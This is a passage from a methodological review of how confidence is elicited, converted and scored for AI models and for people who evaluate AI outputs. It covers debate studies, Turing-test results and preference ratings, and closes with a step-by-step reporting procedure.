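The last column ignores the sign of each error, so totals above and below 100% don't cancel. Qwen3.8-27B's written and token probabilities were wrong in opposite directions. With token probabilities, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With written probabilities, it rejected both in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47.

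Results for more capable models vary. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a more demanding rule, that the probability of an event should equal its average probability across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Of seven frontier models, two came within about two percentage points of meeting this rule on average, while three had persistent errors that varied between questions. Researchers should therefore test each model before folding its reports.

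A model's probabilities can also add up to 100% for two options but not for three. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels totaled 114% on average, and people's separate probabilities also commonly total more than 100%. When Jev divided 100% among the labels in a single question, its probability for a given label differed from the separate one by an average of 9 percentage points. Rescaling the separate probabilities to total 100% did not reduce the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger totals when models rated four options one at a time. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

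Part of any discrepancy may come from rewording the question. Imel and Qi tested this with paraphrases and found that reversing the claim changed the reports two to ten times as much as paraphrasing it did. It also helps to define exactly what the number means. The instructions in *BeliefScope* (2026) define 0 as rejecting the exact statement and accepting its opposite, and tell the model not to rate how persuasive the evidence is.

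If the two probabilities don't add up, a researcher can average the direct and folded estimates:

confidence in A = (a + 1 − b) / 2

In the example, this gives 61%. The squared error of the average is lower than the mean squared error of the two estimates by exactly δ²/4, or 0.0081, but it can still be higher than the squared error of the better estimate. When Imel and Qi fed the averaged numbers back into their simulation, the final Brier score was lower than that of the better original wording for only one of three models. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always outputs 50% passes the test but can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

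### Measuring response error by repeated sampling

Researchers can measure response error more directly in a model than in a person, because a model has no access to its earlier number in a new conversation. If they keep the answer fixed and ask for confidence many times, the variation comes from the confidence report, and having the model answer again each time adds variation from changes in its choice. Researchers can therefore study noise before and after the choice separately.

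Imel and Qi collected 80 reports for each claim and 80 for its opposite. They then calculated two discrepancies:

- the distance of the two average reports' total from 100%
- the average distance from 100% when they paired individual reports.

If a model gives a probability of 20% half of the time and 80% the other half, for both a claim and its opposite, the averages add up to 100%, so the first discrepancy is zero. But individual pairs total 40%, 100% or 160%, so the second discrepancy is 30 points. Random error alone would produce this gap between the two discrepancies. For Llama-3.2-3B, with evidence in the prompt, they were 16.8 and 18.4 points, so most of the error was systematic. Qwen3-4B gave the same number all 80 times under those conditions. The researchers used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, and a higher one could produce more variation.

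Jev's repeated answers differed by 1.2 points on average, whereas those of people with the response error that Juslin and colleagues estimated would differ by about 16 points. If Jev's errors are roughly normal, the response-error model predicts a gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point between half-range and no-choice scores, compared with about three points for people. Random variation between identical requests therefore can't explain a noticeable difference between formats in an AI model this consistent.

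However, repeating the same question may miss errors caused by its wording, so researchers should also paraphrase it and change the order of the options. *Latent Coherence* separates errors that vary with rewording from those that persist. For no-choice reports, averaging before folding then shows whether random error caused part of the overconfidence, as it does for people.

A model that writes 95 as its confidence may also have given substantial probabilities to 85 and 90. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities of their digits, estimates the average that repeated sampling would give after the same preceding text, without the extra samples. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), a user relying on ordinary written confidence had to reject 39.7% of answers to reach at least 98% accuracy on the rest,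 compared with 28.1% when using digit probabilities. The finer scale avoided large jumps between possible cut-offs.

### Comparing models with people

*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared people with two early chatbots on predictions about American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. None were good at giving higher confidence to the predictions that were right.

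The team's later work, published in 2025, also covered trivia and a drawing game. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people and models both tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Only people appeared to adjust their estimates afterwards. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 after finishing. Estimating a total score is a different task from judging an individual answer, so this doesn't contradict the finding that models judge an individual answer better after giving it.

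Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all their question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. On most multiple-choice questions, the models gave every option a probability. On HaluEval, a set of right and deliberately wrong answers, the models rated how likely a supplied answer was to be right. The researchers reported overconfidence there too, but they did not convert ratings below 50% into confidence that the answer was wrong. The result therefore shows only that the models accepted the supplied answers too readily.

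The same experiment gives good evidence of a hard-easy effect. The models estimated a person's age at death, then gave the probability that the estimate was within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The researchers took the true probabilities from American life tables, so chance variation in the number of right answers could not have created the pattern. Models that reasoned before answering showed a much weaker effect than the others.

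The table compares this evidence with the explanations of human confidence.

| Human mechanism or pattern | Evidence in models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own choice | Demonstrated | A visible answer raised confidence, and the tendency to keep it disappeared when it came from another model |
| Leaning towards a stated answer | Demonstrated in some models | Probabilities for opposite statements totalled more than 100%, though GPT-5's hardly did |
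| Hard-easy effect | Resemblance | Confidence changes less than accuracy, but the cause may differ |
| More varied reports near the middle of the scale | Resemblance | GPT-4's repeated reports show this pattern, but any scale leaves less room for variation near its ends |
| Response error that creates a gap between formats | Untested | Researchers have measured the noise, but not its effect on half-range and no-choice scores |
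| Option fixation | Untested | Separate ratings alone can't show whether a model neglected the other answer |
| Lower overconfidence after choosing | Untested | The experiments changed who gave the answer, or whether the model could see it |

The evidence on GPT-4 comes from work by Zhu and Griffiths that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

To test the last mechanism, a researcher could give a model the same two-option questions in three sets of new conversations. In the first set, the model would choose an answer and rate it from 0% to 100%. In the second, it would rate a randomly picked answer with no named author, and the researcher would fold the report. In the third, it would rate its earlier choice, presented as someone else's. Comparing the first and third sets would show the effect of ownership. Comparing the first and second would show whether models,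 like most of the people tested, are less overconfident when they choose first.

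## Asking people who evaluate AI outputs for their confidence

Researchers often ask people who evaluate AI outputs how sure they are of their judgments. The evaluators may be deciding whether a model's answer is right, picking the better of two answers, judging a debate between models, or trying to tell AI output from human work. Forecasting researchers also collect probabilities from people and AI systems on the same questions. Response formats vary a lot, and many don't use probabilities.

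### Judging whether a model's answer is right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and gave the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions without answer options. This was a no-choice protocol, although people also picked their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after giving the probability.

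The researchers compared these reports with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | The model's | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE | People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE | People's, with matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC | The model's | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
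| AUROC | People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC | People's, with matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People given ordinary explanations could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

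The "matched" explanations came from a second experiment, in which the models' explanations were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording fitted the model's own confidence. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, which exaggerates the improvement. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649).

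Overconfidence here means trusting the model too much, which the unfolded gap described earlier measures. With a half-range scale, people would first have to say whether the model was right or wrong, and the overconfidence score would measure how far they overestimated the accuracy of their own verdicts. Suppose someone rates 80 answers at 80%, of which 46 are right, and another 20 at 30%, of which 9 are right. The average rating is 70% and 55% of the answers are right, so this person overrates the model by 15 points. Folding turns each 30% rating into 70% confidence that the answer is wrong. Mean confidence is then 78% and 57% of the verdicts are right, so the overconfidence score is +0.21.

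The two measures can even have opposite signs. A sceptic who gave each of those answers a 20% chance of being correct would underrate the model by 35 points but have an overconfidence score of +0.35. A researcher who wants to know whether people trust a model too much should therefore use the no-choice ratings without folding them.

The choice of questions may also explain some of the excess trust. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the range of the models' confidence fairly evenly, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o got 85% right on a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% on the 336 that people saw. Someone who knew its usual accuracy and said 85% every time would have overrated it by 22 points. For GPT-3.5 the difference was 8 points. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of an explanation's wording or length, because the researchers balanced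 wording and length across questions.

Evaluators are sometimes asked how confident the AI sounds rather than how confident they are themselves. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), annotators gave the lowest and highest chance that the AI seemed to assign to its own answer, judging only by its phrasing. An annotator could correctly say that a model sounds 95% sure while believing that it is wrong, so comparing these numbers with the model's accuracy would not show whether the annotator was overconfident.

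### Judging a debate between models

AI safety researchers are interested in debate because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, then rated their confidence on a full-range scale from 0 to 100. They did this before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

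| Measure | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion right | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges were overconfident after both consultancies and debates, especially when their confidence was above 80%. After a consultancy, their Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The consultancies came first, and the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges to continue to the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement. Scores were similar before this selection, which suggests that it mattered little, though practice may have helped the judges in the debates.

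Rahman and colleagues classed initial confidence of 0–40% as "low", although the chance floor for a true-or-false question is 50%. We can check what judges meant by working out how often their initial answers were right. Let p be that proportion, h the share of right answers that became wrong after the session, and b the share of wrong answers that became right. Then

final accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b

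For low-confidence answers in the debates, final accuracy was 76.7%, h was 11.8% and b was 61.5%, which gives a p of 57%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| Initial confidence | Initially right, debates | Initially right, consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 57% | 49% |
| 40–70% | 56% | 55% |
| 70–100% | 70% | 68% |

When judges gave a low number, they were right about half of the time, which was about as often as when they gave a moderate one. They apparently used low numbers to mean that they were unsure, not that they had probably chosen the wrong answer. Weber and Brewer found much the same in judgments about faces.

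A half-range scale would have prevented this. It would probably have raised the overconfidence score but improved the Brier score, as in the earlier example of guesses reported at 20%. The overconfidence above 80% is less likely to depend on the range, because judges could give those numbers on either scale.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between two statements about little-known science and technology and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Among people who read a debate about the statements and then judged them alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

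In the pooled debate and deliberation data, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence rating of at least 85. Confidence was therefore useful for picking out reliable judgements, a finding that depends only on the order of the ratings. The amount of overconfidence also depends on what the ratings mean. If a rating of 85 means 85%, the people who gave the highest ratings were overconfident by at least 10 points. But the labels suggest that a guess should get 0, even though it has a 50% chance of being right. If 0 means 50%, a rating of 85 means 92.5%, and the gap is at least 17.5 points. The labels don't settle which reading is correct, so the ratings can't be treated as probabilities.

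How the ratings are read can also affect a group's decision. In a confidence-weighted vote, the answer with the highest total confidence wins. Suppose one judge picks A with a rating of 90 and two pick B with a rating of 40 each. A wins by 90 to 80. If we convert the ratings to a half-range scale, with 0 becoming 50%, B wins by 140 to 95. Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in Carro and colleagues' human experiments (65.3%), though simple majority voting was close, at 62.5%.

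An earlier debate study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), did ask for probabilities. Judges divided 100% between two answers to a question about a story they had not read, which is the every-option format. The researchers ranked judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer 90% lost 0.15 points, while one who gave it 10% lost 3.32, so judges could expect to score best by reporting their true confidence. Judges of human debates got 84% right, compared with 74% for consultancy. They were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were very sure.

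In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges of similar questions for a single confidence from 5% to 95%, which is equivalent to 55% to 95% for the answer the judge favours. Across 953 judgements, people were underconfident after debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

That contrast mixes two formats. The researchers took GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from its token probabilities, which could go above 95%. People could report at most 95%, so a person who was certain and always right would look underconfident by five points. But the cap can't explain all of the underconfidence. In debates that people judged from a fixed transcript, they reported at least 75% confidence in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Since judges were right about 88% of the time overall, they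 must have been right about 77% of the time when they reported between 55% and 75%, which is more often than any confidence in that range would imply.

Payments can also change what a confidence rating means. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges moved a slider to one of seven positions between two answers, with the middle meaning "abstain". Each position carried a bonus or a penalty. In one version, judges who were at least 70% likely to be right earned the most, on average, by moving the slider all the way to their chosen answer. If a researcher read that position as 100% confidence, a well-calibrated judge who followed this incentive could appear up to 30 percentage points overconfident.

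### Picking the better of two answers

Companies also ask people to compare two answers from AI models, either to train a model or to rank it against others. *Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere, describes a typical format in which annotators have five choices, from "Completion A is much better" through "Tie" to "Completion B is much better". To calculate win rates, Cohere counted slight and strong preferences equally and each tie as half a win.

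This scale is bipolar: its ends stand for opposite answers and its middle for neither. A no-choice probability scale has the same shape, since 0% and 100% both mean certainty and 50% means indifference. An analyst might therefore fold a preference scale too, treating the side as the choice and the distance from the middle as the confidence.

Ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" can't be used to calculate an overconfidence score, for two reasons. There is often no correct answer to which response is better, so the researcher can't calculate the proportion of correct judgments. The ratings also describe the size of a difference, not how sure the annotator is. An annotator can be certain that A is slightly better, or only suspect that A is much better.

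Strong preferences tend to be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much" better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly" better. Treating these labels as 100% and 75% confidence makes people look overconfident by 26 and 16 percentage points, while treating them as 75% and 60% makes them look almost perfectly calibrated. The data don't determine which values to use, and they measure how consistent people's choices were, not how accurate.

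*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related test on HelpSteer3, a public set of preferences rated from −3 to +3. The test checks whether stronger preferences from some annotators predict which response another annotator will prefer. The results suggest that the strength labels are informative, but according to the paper, they don't show that the labels are equally spaced or calibrated as measures of confidence.

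To score annotators' confidence, researchers could ask for the probability of a defined outcome, such as "What is the probability that most of a panel of ten other annotators will prefer A?" They would need a rule for ties, and the score would measure how well annotators predict the panel, not whether they know which answer is better.

### Telling AI output from human work

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. Participants then picked the one they thought was human and gave their confidence as a percentage. The study tested four systems over 1,023 games, some with different prompts. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like a particular kind of young person, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. The published examples show confidence figures from 80% to 87%, which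 would fit either a half-range scale or a full-range scale used after a choice.

People were right in only 27% of the games against that version of GPT-4.5. On a half-range scale, their overconfidence score would be at least +0.23, even if they all said they were guessing. A full-range scale would allow a lower score, but people who have been fooled have little reason to report confidence below 50%.

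The range also matters for the two-party test in a 2024 paper. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that people who mistook GPT-4 for a human had a mean confidence of 73%, and takes this as a sign that they were not guessing at random. That figure is well above the middle of a 0–100 scale but slightly below the middle of a half-range (50–100) scale, on which people who clicked at random would average 75%. Mean confidence of 73% in wrong answers doesn't establish overconfidence either, because a calibrated person who says 73% is wrong 27% of the time.

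*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, found that most estimates of how well people detect AI content were close to chance, and that only 2 of 24 results for text were reliably above 50%. When accuracy is this low, both half-range and folded no-choice scores are likely to show overconfidence, because response error raises the reported confidence of people who are guessing.

Many detection studies use confidence ratings that can't be turned into an overconfidence score. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people chose which of two texts a human had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) used five phrases, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", for judgements about images. People chose one of the two "certain" phrases for 51.8% of original images but only 22.7% of re-digitised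 ones. Accuracy was also lower for the re-digitised images, so confidence appropriately fell too, but we can't tell from these phrases whether it fell enough to match.

Other researchers use bipolar sliders. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people moved a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that AI had helped create an image of a face. The researchers coded the ends as 0 (definitely human) and 100 (definitely AI), and collected confidence on a separate slider. Someone could put the first slider at 55 and the second at 95, perhaps because they were very sure that the image was hard to classify. Folding the first slider would give a confidence of 55%, even though the person reported being nearly certain on the second.

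*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) had people judge whether statements were truthful using a slider from −50 to +50. The researchers designed the slider to mimic probabilities, so adding 50 to each answer should give an ordinary no-choice report from 0 to 100%. But they told participants that distance from zero represented confidence. A response of +25 could therefore mean a 75% probability or confidence halfway between none and complete.

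### Forecasting questions put to people and AI systems

Forecasting usually uses the no-choice format for both people and AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines the task as giving the probability that a binary event will occur. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks a model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a question will resolve as true. *ForecastBench* (2024) provides forecasts from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, on questions that AI systems also answer.

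As with weather forecasts, whether forecasters look overconfident can depend on whether researchers fold the probabilities, so researchers should say which they did.

Using the same questions matters as much as using the same format. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 prediction-market questions for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. It compares this with Brier scores of 0.15–0.20 and an ECE of 0.03–0.05 for superforecasters, taken from older work on other questions. Differences in question difficulty could explain part of the gap. Folding could also affect the ECE, but not the Brier score.

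### What another format might change

No study appears to have randomly assigned people who evaluate AI outputs to a half-range or a full-range scale. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from research on other tasks and from the arithmetic of the scales.

| Study | Response format | Type | Likely effect of switching to choose, then 50–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Probability that the model's answer is right | No-choice | Would measure confidence in a verdict, not trust in the model |
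| Rahman and colleagues | True or false, then 0–100 | Full-range after a choice | Higher overconfidence score, better Brier score |
| Carro and colleagues | Pick a statement, then 0–100 with verbal labels | Rating | Would make an overconfidence score possible |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues | Divide 100% between two answers | No-choice, every option | Somewhat lower overconfidence score |
| Khan and colleagues | One number from 5% to 95% | No-choice | Unclear, because removing the cap could raise confidence |
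| *Command A* | Five steps from A to B | Rating | None without a defined outcome |
| Jones and Bergen | Pick the human, then a percentage | Half-range or full-range after a choice | None if the scale was already half-range |
| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Pick the human text, then 1–7 | Rating | Would make an overconfidence score possible |
| *ForecastBench* | Probability of an event | No-choice | Would measure confidence in a yes-or-no prediction |

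Comparisons within a study are safer than absolute scores. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study used the same scale for debate and consultancy, so the range alone can't explain why their Brier scores were so different. The same is true of ordinary and matched explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The range could still change the size of these differences if, for example, people used low numbers more often in one condition than in the other.

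Rahman and colleagues' task would suit a test of this, because each claim is either true or false and judges already choose an answer before rating their confidence. Half of the judges could use a 50–100% scale and the rest a 0–100% scale, and both groups could get the same explanation of what the numbers mean.

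## A standard procedure for eliciting, converting and reporting confidence

Two overconfidence scores are comparable only if researchers collected and calculated them in the same way, and standards for AI evaluation do not yet ensure this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed public reports on nine recent models and found no calibration results in any. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, but do not specify the range of the confidence scale. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST invited comments on draft guidance. Princeton University researchers replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft did not cover asking AI systems for their confidence.

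The ten steps below cover both people and models. A dagger (†) marks advice that is a synthesis of the evidence, not a recommendation from a published source.

### Step 1: Define the event

Before choosing a scale, the evaluator writes down the criteria for a correct answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) likewise tells evaluators to define what they are measuring precisely and in advance.

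Researchers should also name the kind of overconfidence they mean. Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds, and note that researchers have often treated overestimation and overplacement (believing that one did better than others) as interchangeable. Someone who expects 18 right answers out of 20 and gets 15 has overestimated their score, but if they expected to beat the average and it was 10, they have not overplaced themselves. Researchers can't measure overplacement by asking people how confident they are in single answers.

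If an AI judge marks the answers, the event is really "the judge will mark this answer as correct". The International Network recommends checking automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), disagreement between AI judges adds an error that more questions do not reduce. Adding another judge may therefore help more than adding questions.†

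### Step 2: Fix the chance floor

The usual floor of 1/k applies only when exactly one of the k options is correct. If more than one is correct, the floor is higher. For example, if two of four options are correct, a random pick has a 50% chance of being right.

Score questions with different floors separately.† Otherwise a change in the mix of questions could look like a change in overconfidence.

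### Step 3: Decide whether respondents choose an answer

The table matches each purpose with a format.†

| Purpose | Format | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test judgement of one's own answers, two options | Choose, then 50–100 | Records the actual choice and rules out misread low numbers | Hides mistakes that respondents notice after choosing |
| Study errors that people notice after a fast response | Choose, then 0–100 | Lets them report that they were probably wrong | Some use low numbers to mean "unsure" |
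| Test judgement of one's own answers, three or more options or none listed | Choose, then 0–100 | Allows confidence as low as the floor | Needs a clear label for a guess |
| Measure trust in a claim, or forecast an event | No choice, 0–100 | Shows directly whether people believe too readily | Noise inflates the folded score |
| Learn how belief is spread over several options | Every option, total 100% | Records the second and third choices too | Takes more work for each question |

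In a no-choice format, pick the stated answer at random for each respondent, so that a lean towards stated answers does not favour the same option every time.† With a model, also decide whether it can see its earlier answer and whom the prompt names as the source, and keep both the same in every condition.†

### Step 4: Set the range, steps and endpoint labels

The format fixes the scale's range, so only the steps and labels remain to be chosen. Steps of five or ten percentage points suit most questions put to people, but rare events need finer steps. The model instructions given earlier include the labels.

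*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) recommends a 0–20 scale for AI models as an alternative to 0–100. It reports the same scale-range experiment as *Rescaling Confidence*. In its prompts, 0 meant "no confidence". To keep the numbers as probabilities, a prompt could instead ask for "chances out of 20", with 10 for an even chance and 5 for a guess among four options.† That wording still needs testing. The 0–100 scale is still better for comparison with published benchmarks, because most of them use it.

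A half-range scale for a model also needs a pilot, since Dai and Wang did not test one.

Payments are part of the format too. Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2014), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, compared unpaid confidence reports with the value people placed on a bet on their own performance. The unpaid reports showed the hard-easy effect, while the bets showed general underconfidence. A cautious person may value a 70% chance of winning $10 at only $6, which would look like 60% confidence. Researchers who pay for confidence reports should therefore pay every group by the same rule.†

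### Step 5: Pilot the format and set the sample size

In a pilot, look for reports outside the range, reports below the chance floor and heavy use of one number. The International Network advises evaluators who revise a protocol to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The pilot should establish whether respondents understand the scale. Choosing the format that gives the lowest overconfidence score would bias the study.†

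To compare two formats, a researcher can use the standard formula for the number of independent judgments per format:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

Here 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting the difference) at 80%. SD is the standard deviation of confidence minus correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an SD of 0.45 and a difference of 0.05, n is about 1,270.

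Published results can supply the SD, because

SD² = Brier score − (overconfidence score)²

Koriat and colleagues' usual procedure produced a Brier score of 0.246 and an overconfidence score of +0.091, which together give an SD of 0.49. With that SD, the study would need about 1,490 judgments per format.

Answers from one person are not independent, since some people are habitually more confident than others. If each person gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, the number of judgments has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table is based on an assumed ρ of 0.05 and a different group of people for each format.

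| Answers per person | Judgments per format | People per format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 1,840 | 185 |
| 40 | 3,750 | 94 |

Asking more people fewer questions is the more efficient way to compare groups, though recruiting people may cost more than asking extra questions. Comparing individuals requires more answers from each person. Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, resampled data from 103 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that estimates of a person's confidence stopped becoming more reliable after roughly 50 trials. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 40 trials were enough for a reliability of 0.90. These figures apply only to confidence. Estimates of a person's accuracy need more trials to become reliable, and so do overconfidence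 scores, which depend on accuracy.

Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this made the standard error of models' scores on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, about three times as large. To make up for that, a researcher would need about nine times as many questions, in the same size of group. A pilot may not reveal the problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation within groups precisely. It is safer to plan for several plausible values of ρ.†

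A pilot can still help measure other sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined how results vary with the choice of AI judge and the wording of its prompt. In his applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small, and a small pilot was enough to calculate proper intervals.

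Fewer questions are needed if a model answers the same ones in both formats. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions, and this also works for two formats. If confidence minus correctness correlates at 0.8 between the formats, about 250 independent questions are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

### Step 6: Collect the raw reports

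Under this procedure, researchers save each number exactly as the respondent gave it, along with the choice, the stated answer, any change of mind and the correct answer. They keep refusals and out-of-range numbers as separate categories, decide in advance how to score them, and also report the result without them.† For a model, they also save the full prompt, the model version and the sampling settings.

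The procedure uses a new conversation for each report and samples each question several times. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task. In Miller's example, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of a model's average score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More repeats could not reduce it by more than two thirds in total, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

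Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, a model's average accuracy on true-or-false questions rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, because the model then always gives its more likely answer. If its reported confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence score would fall by eight percentage points.

### Step 7: Convert the reports

Some studies need no conversion. If one is necessary, researchers should fix the rule before looking at the results, for example by preregistering it, as Michael and colleagues did with their study of models' confidence. Researchers should also keep the raw reports beside the converted ones.

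The table lists which conversions preserve the meaning of a report.†

| From | To | Permitted? | Rule or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, 0–100, exactly two options | Choice and confidence | Yes | Fold reports below 50%, and count reports of exactly 50% as half right |
| No choice, 0–100, one option of three or more | Choice and confidence | No | The report does not show which other option the respondent prefers |
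| Every option, total 100% | Choice and confidence | Yes | Take the option with the highest number, and share the credit equally in a tie |
| Choose, then 50–100, two options | Probability of a stated answer | Yes, for scoring | Use c if it was the chosen answer and 100% − c if not |
| Choose, then 0–100, report below 50% | Half-range confidence | No | Folding overrides the choice, and raising the report to 50% hides a doubt |
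| 50–100 | 0–100 by linear rescaling | No | A guess would become 0%, which means certainly wrong |
| "Chances out of 20" | Percentage | Yes | Multiply by five |
| Rating from "not confident" to "very confident" | Probability | No | The labels don't say what chance each number stands for |
| Separate ratings of two answers that don't total 100% | One confidence figure | Only as an extra analysis | Different formulas give different results, so state the formula and the original total |
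| Token probability | Verbalized confidence | No | They are different measures |
| Interval for a quantity | Confidence in a choice | No | The tasks produce very different overconfidence |
| Estimated number of right answers | Confidence in each answer | No | A total has no information about single answers |

A verbal rating can be converted to the percentage of answers with that rating that were right. If "very confident" answers were right 80% of the time, the rating would become 80%. This conversion can produce useful predictions for new questions, but it can't be used to measure overconfidence, because it sets confidence equal to accuracy.

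Converting a half-range report into the probability of a stated answer lets a researcher score the report alongside no-choice reports, but the conversion can't show what probability the respondent would have given without choosing an answer first.

### Step 8: Score the reports

Researchers should calculate several scores, since each measures something different. Respondents get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this isn't true of expected calibration error (ECE), because respondents can push it towards zero by giving their overall accuracy on the test as their confidence in every answer.

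Researchers still often choose expected calibration error (ECE). *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) reports it for two models, citing TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for clinical prediction models. ECE is a useful addition if the researcher also reports the bin edges and the direction of the error.

For discrimination, AUROC is a sensible default because it works with any number of options.† Dai and Wang recommend meta-d′ alongside ECE, but meta-d′ assumes a task with two possible responses. Rahnev (2025) assessed measures of this ability in people and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. Most also gave inconsistent results when people retook the test. A difference in discrimination between a hard test and an easy one is therefore hard to interpret.

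No-choice reports need to be folded before calculating AUROC if the aim is to measure how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones.† Without folding, AUROC measures how well the respondent tells true statements from false ones, which depends mostly on knowledge. In the earlier example of folding, true statements got reports of 0.9 and 0.4, and false ones 0.2 and 0.7. Before folding, a true statement has the higher report in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. After folding, the right choices have confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.6, so AUROC is 1.

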